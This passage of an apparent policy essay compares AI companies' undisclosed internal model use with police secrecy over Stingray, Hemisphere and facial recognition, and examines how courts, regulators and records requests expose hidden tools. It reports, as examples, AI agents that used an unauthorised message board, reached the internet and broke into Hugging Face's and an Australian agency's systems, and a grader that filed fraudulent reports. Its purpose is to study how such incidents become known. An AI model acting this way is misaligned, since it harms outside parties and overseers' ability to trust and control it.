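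Misaligned behaviour, in which a model does things its developer would not have wanted, could do more damage inside an AI company than elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model doing AI research could distort safety results, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data for later models. The grader with the fraudulent reports came close to distorting safety results, but most of the published incidents look more like determined cheating on a task.

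METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident listed if the company had applied it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the evidence nearly eight weeks late.

The argument about concentrated power is more speculative. Kwon and Casper argue that a company's internal use of AI determines what the public will get later, and how soon, and that outsiders have no say in it. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such systems greatly sped up research, a company could gain a large advantage before its competitors or any government noticed. The fourfold figure for Mythos suggests some speed-up is already happening, but a rise in staff productivity does not necessarily make research four times as fast. Outsiders know even less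 about some other developers. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute says the US government has no visibility into it.

### The companies' reasons for discretion

Some of the reasons are ordinary commercial ones. Charnock and colleagues note that competitors could use information about internal models to learn of a new training run long before release, or to see where in the process a company uses AI. If a company revealed that it was moving much of its computing power to internal use, competitors might feel they had to do the same. Testing each internal model thoroughly also takes time and computing power. Details of the safeguards could also help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. The FBI made a similar argument about suspects and Stingrays, and both arguments justify withholding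 technical details better than they justify hiding the fact of use.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could deal with most of this by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors under a non-disclosure agreement. They concede that companies would still risk embarrassment, since a regulator may dislike what it learns. Companies do feel pressure not to disclose. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic praising OpenAI for publishing its July account of the long-running model despite the "many counter-incentives" to doing so.

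OpenAI explained its silence about the wiki differently. It had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security breach, which has an established procedure, and disclosed it the day after making the connection. According to SiliconANGLE, it saw the wiki messages as another example of misbehaviour it had already described in its research. OpenAI added that the industry has no standard for reporting misalignment. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the company waited for a news story before discussing the wiki publicly.

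### How this differs from police surveillance

A private company can run its own model on its own computers without anyone's permission, whereas the Milwaukee police needed a judge's permission to locate Damian Patrick's phone. There is usually no warrant application or police report that a lawyer might find suspicious, and a company that says nothing about its internal use hasn't misled a court. Some recent laws require reports on this use, but before they applied, companies mostly had no duty to disclose it.

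Police surveillance also has a target, who may have reason to investigate it. Patrick had a lawyer and a conviction to appeal, so he had a strong reason to find out how the police had found him. When a model debugs a training run, nobody outside the company is jailed or even notices. Hugging Face and Services Australia had reason to ask questions only because OpenAI's agents had accessed their systems without being told to. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. If that works, there will be fewer victims, but outsiders will lose one of their few ways of learning about internal models.

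Companies generally want to sell their models, whereas the police had no reason to publicise the Stingray. A model's capabilities therefore often become public within months, even if its earlier use inside the company does not. But a research model that the company never intends to sell may remain entirely secret.

The police officers also knew that they had used a Stingray, whereas OpenAI did not know for weeks what some of its models had done. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the first security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. They had the affected system rebuilt and let the hacking tests resume, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

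## Evidence from court cases

A person on trial can ask a judge to make the government explain how it found him. Daniel Rigmaiden did so persistently in the tax-fraud case that produced the FBI affidavit about bystanders' phones. Police arrested him in Santa Clara, California, on 3 August 2008. Prosecutors said he had filed more than 1,200 false tax returns in other people's names and claimed over $3 million in refunds.

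### How Rigmaiden found the device

Rigmaiden went online through an aircard, a plug-in device that connected his laptop to Verizon's mobile network. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *United States of America v. Daniel David Rigmaiden* (2013), Verizon's records narrowed the card's location to just under a quarter of a square mile. On 16 July 2008, FBI agents walked around an apartment complex in that area with a cell-site simulator until they traced the card to a single apartment.

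The charges became public before any of this did. In 2010 an Arizona newspaper attributed the arrest to a confidential informant, according to HuffPost's *Daniel David Rigmaiden Case Reveals Stingray Cell Phone Tracker's Covert Use*. An informant did exist, but had never met Rigmaiden and knew him only as "the Hacker".

Rigmaiden fell out with five lawyers in succession and then represented himself from jail. According to the podcast episode *Stingray Part II*, he went through more than 15,000 pages of court documents and investigative records before he found the word "stingray" in a paper from the US Postal Inspection Service. Now that he had a name to ask about, he filed repeated motions for details of the device.

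The government did not admit until 2011 that it had used the device. Even then, prosecutors maintained that this was not a search, partly because a Verizon customer could not reasonably expect privacy. They argued this for more than a year before reversing themselves. Legal experts quoted in the Benton Institute's *Feds Shift Tracking Defense* saw the reversal as a way to protect the device's secrecy. The prosecutors more or less confirmed this when they told the court they were conceding the point to "avoid unnecessary disclosure", as Engadget's *DoJ* (2011) reported that November. If both sides agree that something was a search, the judge has less need to learn how the equipment works.

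Judge David Campbell let the government withhold some technical information under a legal privilege for law enforcement. In return, Rigmaiden got a list of agreed facts, including that the FBI had used a cell-site simulator, that the simulator had briefly interrupted his service, and that the FBI had destroyed all its data shortly after the arrest. The exposure lag was at most about three years and four months, from the search in July 2008 to the reports of November 2011.

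### The Justice Department emails and the ruling

Rigmaiden asked the court to suppress the evidence as unlawfully obtained. Days before the hearing in March 2013, the ACLU of Northern California gave the court internal Justice Department emails from May 2011, which it had obtained through a public-records lawsuit. In one, the San Francisco prosecutor Miranda Kane wrote that magistrate judges, who handle applications for pen register orders, doubted whether such an order was enough to authorise a simulator. She added that many agents were still using the technology in the field, "although the pen register application does not make that explicit".

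*DOJ Emails Show Feds Were Less Than "Explicit" With Judges* (Lye, 2013) argues that the emails proved the government had kept information from judges for at least three years. Lye, an ACLU lawyer, also argued this in court, but Judge Campbell was not convinced. Prosecutors in Rigmaiden's case had obtained a warrant as well as a pen register order, and Campbell did not think emails from 2011 could establish what prosecutors should have known in 2008. His reasoning is fair for that case, but the emails are still good evidence about the other applications in the district, where agents had relied on a pen register order alone.

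At the hearing, a government lawyer told Campbell that using these devices was "a very common practice", and that in many parts of the country the FBI got permission through the kind of order normally used to log calls. Lye noted that such facts were hard to find because the orders are usually sealed.

Campbell refused to suppress the evidence on 8 May 2013. He ruled that the law did not protect Rigmaiden's privacy in the apartment, the laptop or the Verizon account because Rigmaiden had obtained them under false identities. He compared Rigmaiden to a burglar in an empty summer cabin, who may expect not to be disturbed but has no right to be there. Campbell also found the warrant sufficient because it named the aircard and authorised a "mobile tracking device", and a warrant does not have to describe the method of a search. It did not mention that the device would also pick up signals from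 the neighbours' phones, but Campbell considered this a detail of how agents carried out the search and found that the omission had not misled the magistrate about the device's purpose.

Rigmaiden was released for time served, according to emptywheel, and kept investigating the devices. He had lost his motion, but the admission was already public. A defendant can expose a tool without winning, but he needs a reason to keep asking. Rigmaiden's reasons were a 74-count indictment and years in jail.

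### "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court"

In Baltimore, the phrase "target phone" in a police report led public defender Janine Meckler to the Stingray. Police were waiting for her client, Deon Batty, when he stepped off a bus in February 2013. He handed over a phone, and it rang when an officer dialled the number of a 77-year-old woman who had been robbed at gunpoint the night before. Meckler could not work out how police had known he was on that bus. Hours before the trial in September 2014, she found the phrase, which she had not noticed in 25 years of practice, in a report from a specialist police team. She then learned about the Stingray by calling another lawyer and searching Google. When she raised it at a hearing, the prosecutor asked the judge to stop her questions, and she told Capital News Service that this was when she knew she "had something".

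That same month, in another Baltimore case, Judge Barry Williams excluded a phone from evidence because a police sergeant, asked why officers had stopped the suspect, would only mention "homeland security" issues. In November, Detective John Haley refused to answer a defence lawyer's questions in a third Baltimore case, citing the FBI agreement. "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court," Williams told him. The prosecutors withdrew the evidence, so Haley did not have to answer.

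The extent of the department's simulator use became public on 8 April 2015, in a carjacking and robbery case against Nicholas West and a juvenile. Emmanuel Cabreja, a detective on the same team as Haley, testified that the department had used simulators about 4,300 times since 2007. *Baltimore police often surveil cellphones amid U.S. secrecy* (Gillum and Linderman, 2015) reports that the defence lawyer, Joshua Insley, asked Cabreja whether the agreement told him to withhold evidence from the prosecutor and the court, even if they ordered him to produce it, and Cabreja answered "Yes." He had also ignored a subpoena to bring the device to court.

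The agreement entered the public court file in that case. Cabreja was right about the court, but the agreement's text suggests he was wrong about prosecutors, because the State's Attorney's office had also signed it.

The figure of 4,300 is probably too low. Another detective, Michael Dressel, testified that it covered only uses with a court order and that there was no record of how many others there were, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *'SCANDALOUS': A Detective Just Revealed Baltimore's HUGE Secret Surveillance Program*. Without Insley's questions, the public might have waited much longer to learn even this figure.

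### *Andrews* and *Copes*

Kerron Andrews was wanted for shooting three people. On 5 May 2014 Haley used a Hailstorm, a newer model of the Stingray, to trace his phone to a house in Baltimore. Police found Andrews on the couch and arrested him on a valid warrant. They then got a warrant to search the house and found a gun in the cushions.

His lawyer needed a year to learn about the Hailstorm. The first two sets of discovery papers, in July 2014, did not mention how police had found him. In November the lawyer asked directly. The prosecution replied in January 2015 that it did "not possess information related to the method used". On 6 May, four weeks after Cabreja's testimony, a prosecutor wrote in an email that she understood police had used a stingray and that she was waiting for the paperwork.

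The trial court excluded the gun, the first time any American court had suppressed evidence from the warrantless use of a simulator, according to The Intercept's *No, Turning on Your Phone Is Not Consenting to Being Tracked* (2016). Maryland's second-highest court upheld the decision on 30 March 2016. Leahy (2016), in *State of Maryland v. Kerron Andrews*, reasoned as follows:

1. People reasonably expect that police will not turn their phones into real-time tracking devices, so using a simulator is a search and needs a warrant or its equivalent.
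2. The police had only a pen register order. Their application said they would find Andrews by learning which numbers his phone called and received, which is not how a Hailstorm works.
3. To judge whether a search is reasonable, a court must know why and how police will carry it out. An agreement that keeps this from the court "obstructs the court's ability to make the necessary constitutional appraisal".
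4. Without the Hailstorm's result, the application to search the house contained nothing to justify a search. The officers could not plead good faith, because their own unlawful search had supplied the only grounds for the warrant.

The phone in Andrews's pocket stayed in evidence, since police had found it during a lawful arrest.

Sixteen months later Maryland's highest court reached the opposite result on very similar police work. In February 2014 detectives were investigating the murder of Ina Jenkins, a homeless woman whose burned body had been found behind a vacant house. A phone she had used was missing but still active. The detectives got a court order, and Haley's team traced the phone to an apartment building across the street. Robert Copes answered the door there, and a detective recognised him from shop videos that showed him with Jenkins. Police later found her blood in his apartment.

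In *State of Maryland v. Robert L. Copes, Jr*, McDonald (2017) wrote for a four-to-three majority. The majority held that the evidence could stay in because courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and these detectives had acted in reasonable good faith. It therefore did not decide whether using the simulator was a search or whether the order was equivalent to a warrant. Lawyers for both the prosecutors and the police had approved the application form. Police had used the form since 2007, and one detective had never known a judge to refuse it or express doubt about it.

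This reasonably describes what the detectives believed, but it does not explain well why the judges had never objected. Police used the form to request a "cellular tracking device" that could "initiate a signal". They did not disclose on the form that they would operate a fake phone mast, and the FBI agreement discouraged anyone from explaining this. The intermediate court had rejected the good-faith argument in Copes's case for roughly this reason. The majority accepted the argument and so counted years of unquestioned use in the government's favour, even though secrecy had probably helped to prevent questions.

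*Copes* also mattered to people convicted earlier. Fortune (2016) reported that after *Andrews*, Baltimore's public defender was reviewing nearly 2,000 investigations and had identified 200 in which defendants went to prison on evidence now in doubt. Many of those investigations presumably relied on the same form, so after *Copes* the defendants' lawyers had much less to gain from proving that police had used the device. Since October 2014, state law has required probable cause for real-time phone tracking, so the old form is unlikely to matter in newer cases.

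### Bargains and withdrawn evidence

A robbery case in Tallahassee, Florida, shows how much prosecutors would give up to keep a cell-site simulator secret. Tadrae McKenzie and two friends had used BB guns to rob a small-time dealer of $130 worth of marijuana. The charge, robbery with a deadly weapon, carried at least four years in prison. McKenzie's lawyers worked out that police had used a simulator, and a judge ordered the police to show it to them. The prosecutors offered a plea deal instead. McKenzie pleaded guilty to a second-degree misdemeanour and got six months' probation, the Washington Post reported in February 2015.

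Most such plea bargains get no press coverage. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the public defender Jason Ricke asked whether officers had used a simulator to find Stephon Summers in an apartment in January 2015, and received a plea offer in reply. Summers, who could have faced 25 years, accepted seven years for violating probation and a concurrent five years for a weapons charge. The deal was probably sensible for him, but the question about the device went unanswered. Even in West's case, the two sides began plea negotiations right after Cabreja testified, according to an article collected by the Cato Institute.

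A defense lawyer's duty is to the client, not the public, so a good enough offer from prosecutors ends the inquiry. It also ends when prosecutors withdraw the evidence, as they did before Judge Williams. Often there is no public record that anyone asked about the surveillance.

Lawyers did get better at asking about simulators. The ACLU's *VICTORY* recounts how the group won the release of courtroom testimony in which police described driving a simulator through an area to find the right apartment complex, then walking round it with a handheld one. *StingRays*, a guide for defence lawyers, lists signs that police may have used the device and what to request in discovery. In one Maryland case the sign was an exchange of text messages between two detectives. In another, the charging papers called the device a "confidential source", which a lawyer would naturally take to mean a person.

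### Facial recognition

Police have similarly kept facial recognition out of case files. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported on police records from 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years. Its reporters compared records of facial recognition searches with the arrest reports in the same cases, and interviewed people police had arrested. Officers routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Some wrote that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer.

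The reporters started from the searches and then checked the court papers, so they could find cases that no defence lawyer had noticed. Their sample was not random, because it included only departments that kept usable records and agreed to release them. Departments with more to hide may be the most likely to refuse. The investigation is strong evidence that non-disclosure was common in these departments, but it does not give a national rate.

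Some states now require police or prosecutors to tell defendants when police used the tool. Washington and Colorado already required disclosure before trial when the Post's article appeared. Maryland's law took effect that month and entitles the defence to know which system police used and which databases they searched. Under such laws, defendants no longer have to guess that the tool exists, but the laws don't help people whom police searched for and never charged.

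### How rarely a use came to light

Most uses of a simulator never reach a courtroom. Howard County, Maryland, used its device at least 129 times from 2011, leading to at least 27 arrests, or about one for every five uses. Its 41 drug investigations led to only one arrest, partly because police were using the device to identify phones for later wiretaps. In Baltimore, USA Today linked simulators to 837 criminal cases, also about one for every five of the 4,300 uses there. One figure counts arrests and the other counts criminal cases, and reporters will have missed some Baltimore cases, but both suggest that most uses produced no defendant who could object.

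The Baltimore figure also gives a rough upper limit on the chance that a court case would expose any one use. If police spread the 4,300 uses evenly from the start of 2007 to April 2015, they made about 520 a year, or about 3,200 before they tracked Batty's phone in February 2013. Suppose that no Baltimore court had exposed any of those 3,200 by his trial, 19 months later. If each use had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of exposure, the probability that all of them stayed hidden would have been 0.999 to the power of 3,200, or about 4%. The true chance was therefore probably below one in 1,000 per use.

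Several of these assumptions are doubtful. An earlier exposure may have gone unreported, which would raise the limit, and counting the uses without court orders would lower it. The uses were certainly not independent, because each use's chance of exposure was tiny for years and then rose sharply for all of them when Meckler and a few colleagues learned what to look for. The device then came up in several cases within eight months.

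### Subpoenas and lawsuits against AI companies

Internal AI use seldom leads to a case with a defendant who could challenge it in court, so someone else has to have a legal claim. The most likely claimants are regulators, customers, employees and accident victims.

Regulators have the best tools for uncovering undisclosed AI use. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

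The FTC can ask a company for every document about safety incidents without knowing any model's name. Prosecutors could dismiss a defendant's question about hidden surveillance as a fishing expedition, but the Supreme Court held in 1950 that the FTC may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated". Most of the incidents OpenAI has published involved models in training or evaluation, so an honest response would very likely describe some unreleased models.

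An FTC investigation is a limited way to reveal undisclosed AI use. The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and using a model in-house is neither unless the company has misled people about it or harmed them. The law also keeps what companies hand over in such an investigation confidential. The FTC may learn of an undisclosed model this autumn, but the public may hear of it only if the agency later sues or announces a settlement.

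Civil suits are more public but take longer to reach the evidence. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported their claim that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. If the case reaches discovery, the subscribers will want to know whether any company slowed down, which would make release plans relevant, along with any finished models the companies were holding back. The companies might also want to produce this evidence, to prove they were still competing.

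The case may well not reach discovery. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to first set out facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Public speeches in favour of the same policy are weak evidence of an agreement, and American law generally protects companies that jointly lobby the government.

Civil discovery has already revealed secret work inside an AI company. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit by authors, described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, at least five million of them in June 2021, and had later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. The 2021 downloads became public about four years after they happened. The plaintiffs had a clear injury and a good idea of what to ask for, because Anthropic had copied their own work, but someone who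 suspects that a company has an unreleased model has neither advantage.

Victims of an escaped model are better placed to get evidence through the courts. Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI over the July break-in and asked for the agents' logs, much as WhatsApp sued the spyware maker NSO Group after an attack on its users. But a victim may see little reason to sue if the company has apologised and helped.

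A dismissed employee who claims retaliation would know which model to ask about and could name the relevant documents. Rigmaiden was held up for years because he lacked this kind of knowledge. But many employment contracts require disputes to go to private arbitration, where there is no public file.

### What a protective order would hide

Obtaining documents through a lawsuit does not make them public. In a federal civil suit, the judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see trade secrets and other confidential business information. The company marks its most sensitive papers so that the opposing lawyers and approved experts can read them but the lawyers' clients cannot. In a case about an unreleased model, the company would almost certainly seek this protection for the model's design, training data, test results and computing budget, and probably for its internal name.

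Documents are more likely to become public once a party relies on them in court. In California's federal courts, a company generally needs "compelling reasons" to seal documents that bear closely on the merits of a case, but only "good cause" to seal those filed in routine discovery disputes. An internal model would therefore be most likely to appear in a public ruling if the judge had to consider it to decide the case, as Alsup had to consider the books.

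A judge could also put a tool's use on the record while keeping its technical details secret, as Campbell did with the FBI's device. For an AI company, that might mean an agreed statement that it used a certain unreleased model for certain work between certain dates. The company could still avoid making that statement by settling first. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion before trial, less than three months after Alsup's ruling.

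## Evidence from public-records requests

In the United States, anyone can ask a public body for its documents without being on trial or having suffered any harm. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers federal agencies, and each state has its own law for state and local bodies. Requests work especially well when many agencies hold the same document, because each agency decides separately what to black out. The FBI's secrecy agreement for cell-site simulators became public this way over eighteen months.

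### Piecing together the FBI agreement

The FBI itself released the earliest copy in October 2013, after EPIC sued. According to MuckRock, a website that helps people file records requests, the FBI withheld three of the six pages entirely. It also censored the title and the passages showing that the form was for state and local police, so readers could hardly tell what kind of document it was.

In April 2014 the FBI revealed more while trying to keep records secret. The ACLU of Arizona was suing the Tucson police for Stingray documents, and the head of the FBI's tracking technology unit wrote an affidavit supporting the police. In it, he confirmed that the FBI had non-disclosure agreements with state and local police and quoted from them, including the argument that suspects would take countermeasures.

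The Tacoma police in Washington state released their copy that September to Phil Mocek, who had filed his request through MuckRock. MuckRock's *Before they could track cell phone data* reports that four of the six pages were blacked out, but the title, the signatures and two opening paragraphs were readable. Those paragraphs revealed the roles of Harris and the FCC in imposing the agreement. MuckRock could now recognise the FBI's 2013 document as the blank form of the same agreement. The ACLU used the Tucson affidavit to fill in some of the text that Tacoma had blacked out.

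Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension had refused to give its copy to the public, the press or even the state legislature, according to the Star Tribune. In November 2014, the state office that interprets the records law ruled that the bureau could not withhold the contract in full, since standard clauses, dates and names are normally public. The copy the newspaper obtained in December had eleven conditions, six of them readable. MuckRock's *Law enforcement divided over releasing StingRay docs* explains that these six either banned disclosure or required police to warn the FBI beforehand. Those warnings would also be public records, so MuckRock planned to request them.

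Erie County released the complete text of the agreement on 7 April 2015, after Judge Patrick NeMoyer ordered it to. The text revealed the conditions about dropping cases and getting the FBI's approval for what police told a court. The earliest known agreement dates from July 2011, so the full terms stayed secret for about three years and nine months. The sheriff's other records showed 47 uses of the device in four years and apparently only one court order. The ACLU's *Erie County Sheriff Records Reveal Invasive Use of "Stingray" Technology* (2015) points out that this contradicted the sheriff's own remarks.

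Because the FBI used a standard form, anyone could compare Erie County's copy with a censored one to find the missing words. The Center for Human Rights and Privacy did this with a copy from Phoenix in May 2015. Someone who asks fifty agencies for the same document needs only one to release it in full, whether by choice, by mistake or under a court order. The FBI had tried to prevent this. In an email to the Minnesota bureau, a supervisor offered a letter of support and a meeting with FBI lawyers, and suggested that some earlier disclosures might have been unlawful and so should not count as public. In late May 2015 the Minnesota bureau released its own uncensored copy by mistake.

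One unredacted copy of the FBI's non-disclosure agreement showed the terms for every police department, but not which departments had signed. MuckRock asked the FBI for a list of them. The FBI replied that its files could not be searched for one, and on appeal the Justice Department argued instead that the list would reveal investigative techniques, according to MuckRock's *FBI changes tactics on StingRay NDA denials*. MuckRock's *Justice Department withholds cell phone tracking docs it's already released* reports that in September 2015, days after issuing a policy that promised more transparency about simulators, the Justice Department upheld the FBI's refusal to release the individual agreements. Techdirt's *Tacoma Police Sued Over Heavily-Redacted Stingray Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2015) reports that Tacoma was still withholding its unredacted copy that October, when someone sued over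 it.

Purchase records sometimes revealed what police would not disclose. The Los Angeles police would not say whether they had any simulator documents, but the Center for Human Rights and Privacy found that the city council had approved up to $260,000 for a phone tracking system in 2005 and accepted a donated StingRay II in 2010. Invoices showed that Tacoma police had bought their first Stingray in 2007. Local judges learned about the device from a newspaper story in August 2014 and then required police to disclose in their applications any plan to use it, according to Government Technology's *FBI Agreement Requires Tacoma Police to Hide Surveillance Use*.

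### Hemisphere

Mocek and the Star Tribune knew what they were looking for, but Drew Hendricks, a peace activist in Washington state, found a secret programme by chance. He had sent a series of records requests to West Coast police agencies to help with a lawsuit that accused an Army analyst of infiltrating antiwar groups. One reply included 27 training slides about a programme called Hemisphere, which he gave to the New York Times. *Drug Agents Use Vast Phone Trove, Eclipsing N.S.A.'s* (Shane and Moynihan, 2013) described the programme on 1 September. Shane said in Democracy Now!'s *In Secret AT&T Deal, U.S. Drug Agents Given Access to 26 Years* that Hendricks thought an agency had included the slides by accident. Shane had searched a news database and the web and found no earlier mention of the programme, although it was not classified.

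Hemisphere was a service that the phone company AT&T had provided to drug investigators since 2007. An investigator with a suspect's number sent an administrative subpoena, a demand for records that an agency can issue without a judge's approval. AT&T's analysts, whose salaries the government paid, then searched the company's records of who had called whom, when, for how long and sometimes from where. The database went back to 1987 and grew by about four billion records a day. It included calls made by other companies' customers if those calls had passed through AT&T's equipment.

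Its most valuable feature was finding replacement phones. EFF explains that if a suspect threw a phone away, an algorithm could search for a new number with a similar calling pattern. Speed was also an advantage. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019) reports that, according to DEA staff, AT&T replied within 48 hours, while other companies took one to three months.

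One of Hendricks's slides instructed users to "never refer to Hemisphere in any official document". Once Hemisphere had identified a number, investigators sent a second subpoena to the suspect's own phone company for records of the same calls. They cited only that subpoena in reports, affidavits and testimony. Because of this practice, known as parallel construction, a defendant would see only an ordinary, valid demand for phone records.

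The second subpoena also had an innocent purpose, since Hemisphere did not always hold all of a suspect's calls. The inspectors found nothing inherently wrong with using a second subpoena to re-create evidence, but warned against doing so to keep prosecutors from working out what they had to disclose. AT&T also wanted secrecy, and its contract let agencies use the data as evidence only when no other admissible evidence was available, EFF reported in *AT&T Requires Police to Hide Hemisphere Phone Spying* (Common Dreams, 2016).

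The exposure lag was about six and a half years. When the story came out, the Justice Department called subpoenas for drug dealers' phone records a "bread-and-butter tactic". It did not mention that officials had been questioning whether parts of Hemisphere were legal since its first year. The inspectors had described these doubts in their 2019 report, but the public version blacked them out until March 2025. The new version describes four occasions:

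- In August 2007 a DEA supervisor asked the agency's lawyers to confirm that they approved of the programme. They replied with a question about its location data. The inspectors found no evidence that anyone answered it or that the lawyers returned to the issue.
- In February 2008 a senior DEA agent warned that the way Hemisphere reused subpoenas might cause "major problems for DEA". The agency wrote rules that August, but a supervisor who ran one of the Hemisphere centres for five years had never seen them.
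- In August 2010 the FBI's top lawyer raised concerns and the FBI stopped using Hemisphere. It resumed in March 2011, without the location data and with limits on the more advanced searches.
- In January 2013 a DEA lawyer finished a draft analysis. She thought the subpoenas were valid, but that it might be "prudent" not to collect location data with them, because the law was unsettled. The DEA never issued the analysis and went on collecting the data.

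The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General criticised the DEA for using Hemisphere for more than five years before completing a serious legal analysis, but did not decide whether the programme was lawful. The strongest sign of doubt about its legality is that the FBI stopped using a useful tool for months. However, the inspectors thought the FBI was probably reacting to their recent criticism of how it had obtained phone records, so the FBI may have been more cautious than the law required.

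The suspension stayed secret for more than 14 years, and for most of that time Hemisphere itself was public knowledge. After 2013, defendants and legislators could argue about the programme without knowing that government lawyers had shared some of their concerns. It is unclear whether a records request produced the 2025 release. The Cato Institute's *Cato FOIA Win* says the release apparently resulted from the institute's own appeal, which succeeded in September 2024, whereas the inspectors' notice cites questions from congressional committees and the inspectors' own disagreement with the censorship. Both accounts may be partly right, but the inspectors were in a better position to know why the release happened.

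Organisations that requested Hemisphere records learned new facts slowly. EPIC asked the DEA for documents in September 2013, got no answer and sued in February 2014. The DEA then produced several hundred pages, almost all entirely blacked out. A 2018 release revealed that the FBI and the border agency had used the database, but in 2019 a judge let the DEA keep the names of other users secret. EFF sued the DEA and the California attorney general in 2015 and found that agencies had censored their documents inconsistently.

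Publicity did not end the programme either. Senator Wyden (2023) wrote to the attorney general that the White House stopped funding Hemisphere in 2013, but the service continued with other federal money under the name "Data Analytical Services". White House funding resumed in 2017. Anyone who requested records using the old name might have missed the later ones. In September 2024 the Biden administration told Wyden's office that it had stopped funding the programme, according to The Intercept's *DEA Insiders Warned About Legality of Phone Tracking Program*.

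### Clearview AI

A records request also provided the lead for the New York Times report that made Clearview AI widely known in January 2020. The company had copied billions of photos from social media and other websites so that police could identify a stranger from a picture. In 2019, Freddy Martinez of Open the Government and Beryl Lipton of MuckRock were asking police departments for their facial recognition records. Atlanta's reply included a legal memo in which Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general, assured police that they could lawfully use Clearview's product. Martinez told the Times reporter Kashmir Hill about the memo that November.

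A records request started the investigation, but ordinary reporting produced most of the story. The documents showed that Clearview existed and was selling to police, but not how widely police used its product. The company told Hill that more than 600 agencies had started using it in the past year. She also interviewed investors and police officers. When officers ran her photo through the app at her request, Clearview representatives called them to ask whether they were talking to the press.

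Indiana's state police had begun trying Clearview's product in February 2019, so the lag before exposure was at least eleven months, far shorter than for the Stingray or Hemisphere. One likely reason is that Clearview offered its product to hundreds of departments in a short time, and any of those departments could have released its own emails.

### Exemptions, delays and refusals to confirm

Records laws let agencies withhold many kinds of information, including investigative techniques. In February 2015 the Boston police used such an exemption to refuse every document about Stingrays, even those about budgets. Delay can keep records from the public almost as effectively. Rich Neumeister, the open-government advocate who first pressed Minnesota's agencies for cell-site simulator records, complained that the state bureau had taken 13 months to produce a contract that was almost entirely redacted.

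An agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records. American lawyers call this a "Glomar response", after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in an attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In the 1970s the agency would neither confirm nor deny having records about its efforts to keep the story out of the press. Such a response makes sense when saying whether a file exists would reveal a secret, such as whether police are watching a particular person. The requester learns less from it than from an ordinary refusal, which confirms that there are records to sue for.

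The ACLU got this answer in 2021, five months after it asked the FBI for recent simulator agreements. Seven years earlier, an FBI official had confirmed in the Tucson case that the bureau made such agreements. The ACLU sued and received a first batch of records in June 2022, and in April 2023 the FBI released some of the text it had blacked out.

The FBI also refused to confirm or deny that it had an agreement with Tacoma, even after Tacoma had released its copy. It gave the same answer about a contract with Harris, although Tacoma had released an FBI letter that cited the contract by number, according to the Center for Human Rights and Privacy (2015). American courts generally allow a federal agency to keep refusing until it has officially acknowledged the information itself, so a city's disclosure does not force the agency to confirm it. A requester can often get the facts from the city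 instead, but only if the city has them.

### What these laws can reach at AI companies

Private companies do not have to answer public-records requests, so a requester can obtain an AI company's documents only if a public body holds copies. A public body could have copies if it bought a model, tested one or corresponded with the company about one.

Purchase records are the least promising, because a company does not sell a model that it keeps for its own staff. They could still reveal a model given to a few outsiders before general release. If the cyber defenders selected for early access include a public hospital or a city-owned utility, its emails and contracts would be open to requests, subject to security exemptions. If the company used a standard secrecy agreement, one unredacted copy would reveal the terms for every recipient, as Erie County's copy of the FBI's agreement did. But far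 fewer public bodies would hold a copy than held the FBI's agreement, so a release is less likely.

Government testers probably hold better evidence. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, access to major new models before release. Its files could show that a model existed on a certain date and what it could do. But FOIA exempts confidential business information, and in 2019 the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use. The exemption now generally applies if the company keeps the information private and the government promised to do the same. Test results for an unreleased model would very likely qualify.

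Letters and emails about an incident could reveal more about a company's AI use, because the company has to explain what its model was doing. The papers on OpenAI's Medicare breach show how informative such correspondence can be. They became public through the Australian parliament, but they were already in government files, so someone might have obtained at least some of them through a records request.

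Local governments also hold records about data centres. The Oregonian asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centres used, and the city sued to withhold the figures, arguing that they were a trade secret. It gave up in December 2022, after 13 months, and the figures showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Such records can help to estimate a data centre's size, but they do not identify the models running in it.

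The most useful documents would be those that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to send to the state, including summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. But the law's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts those assessments from release, along with reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees covered by the law's whistleblower rules. The official summary of the bill, in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, describes a system for submitting the internal-use assessments "confidentially".

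The Minnesota ruling required an agency to review a contract line by line and release the harmless parts. A requester in California could not expect the same, because the state's exemption covers the whole incident report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that state officials may share these reports with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state bodies. A federal agency's copy would fall under FOIA instead, but the agency could probably withhold it as confidential business information. Requesters may be more likely to succeed if they ask for the number of reports the state has received, or for officials' emails about the arrangements for receiving them.

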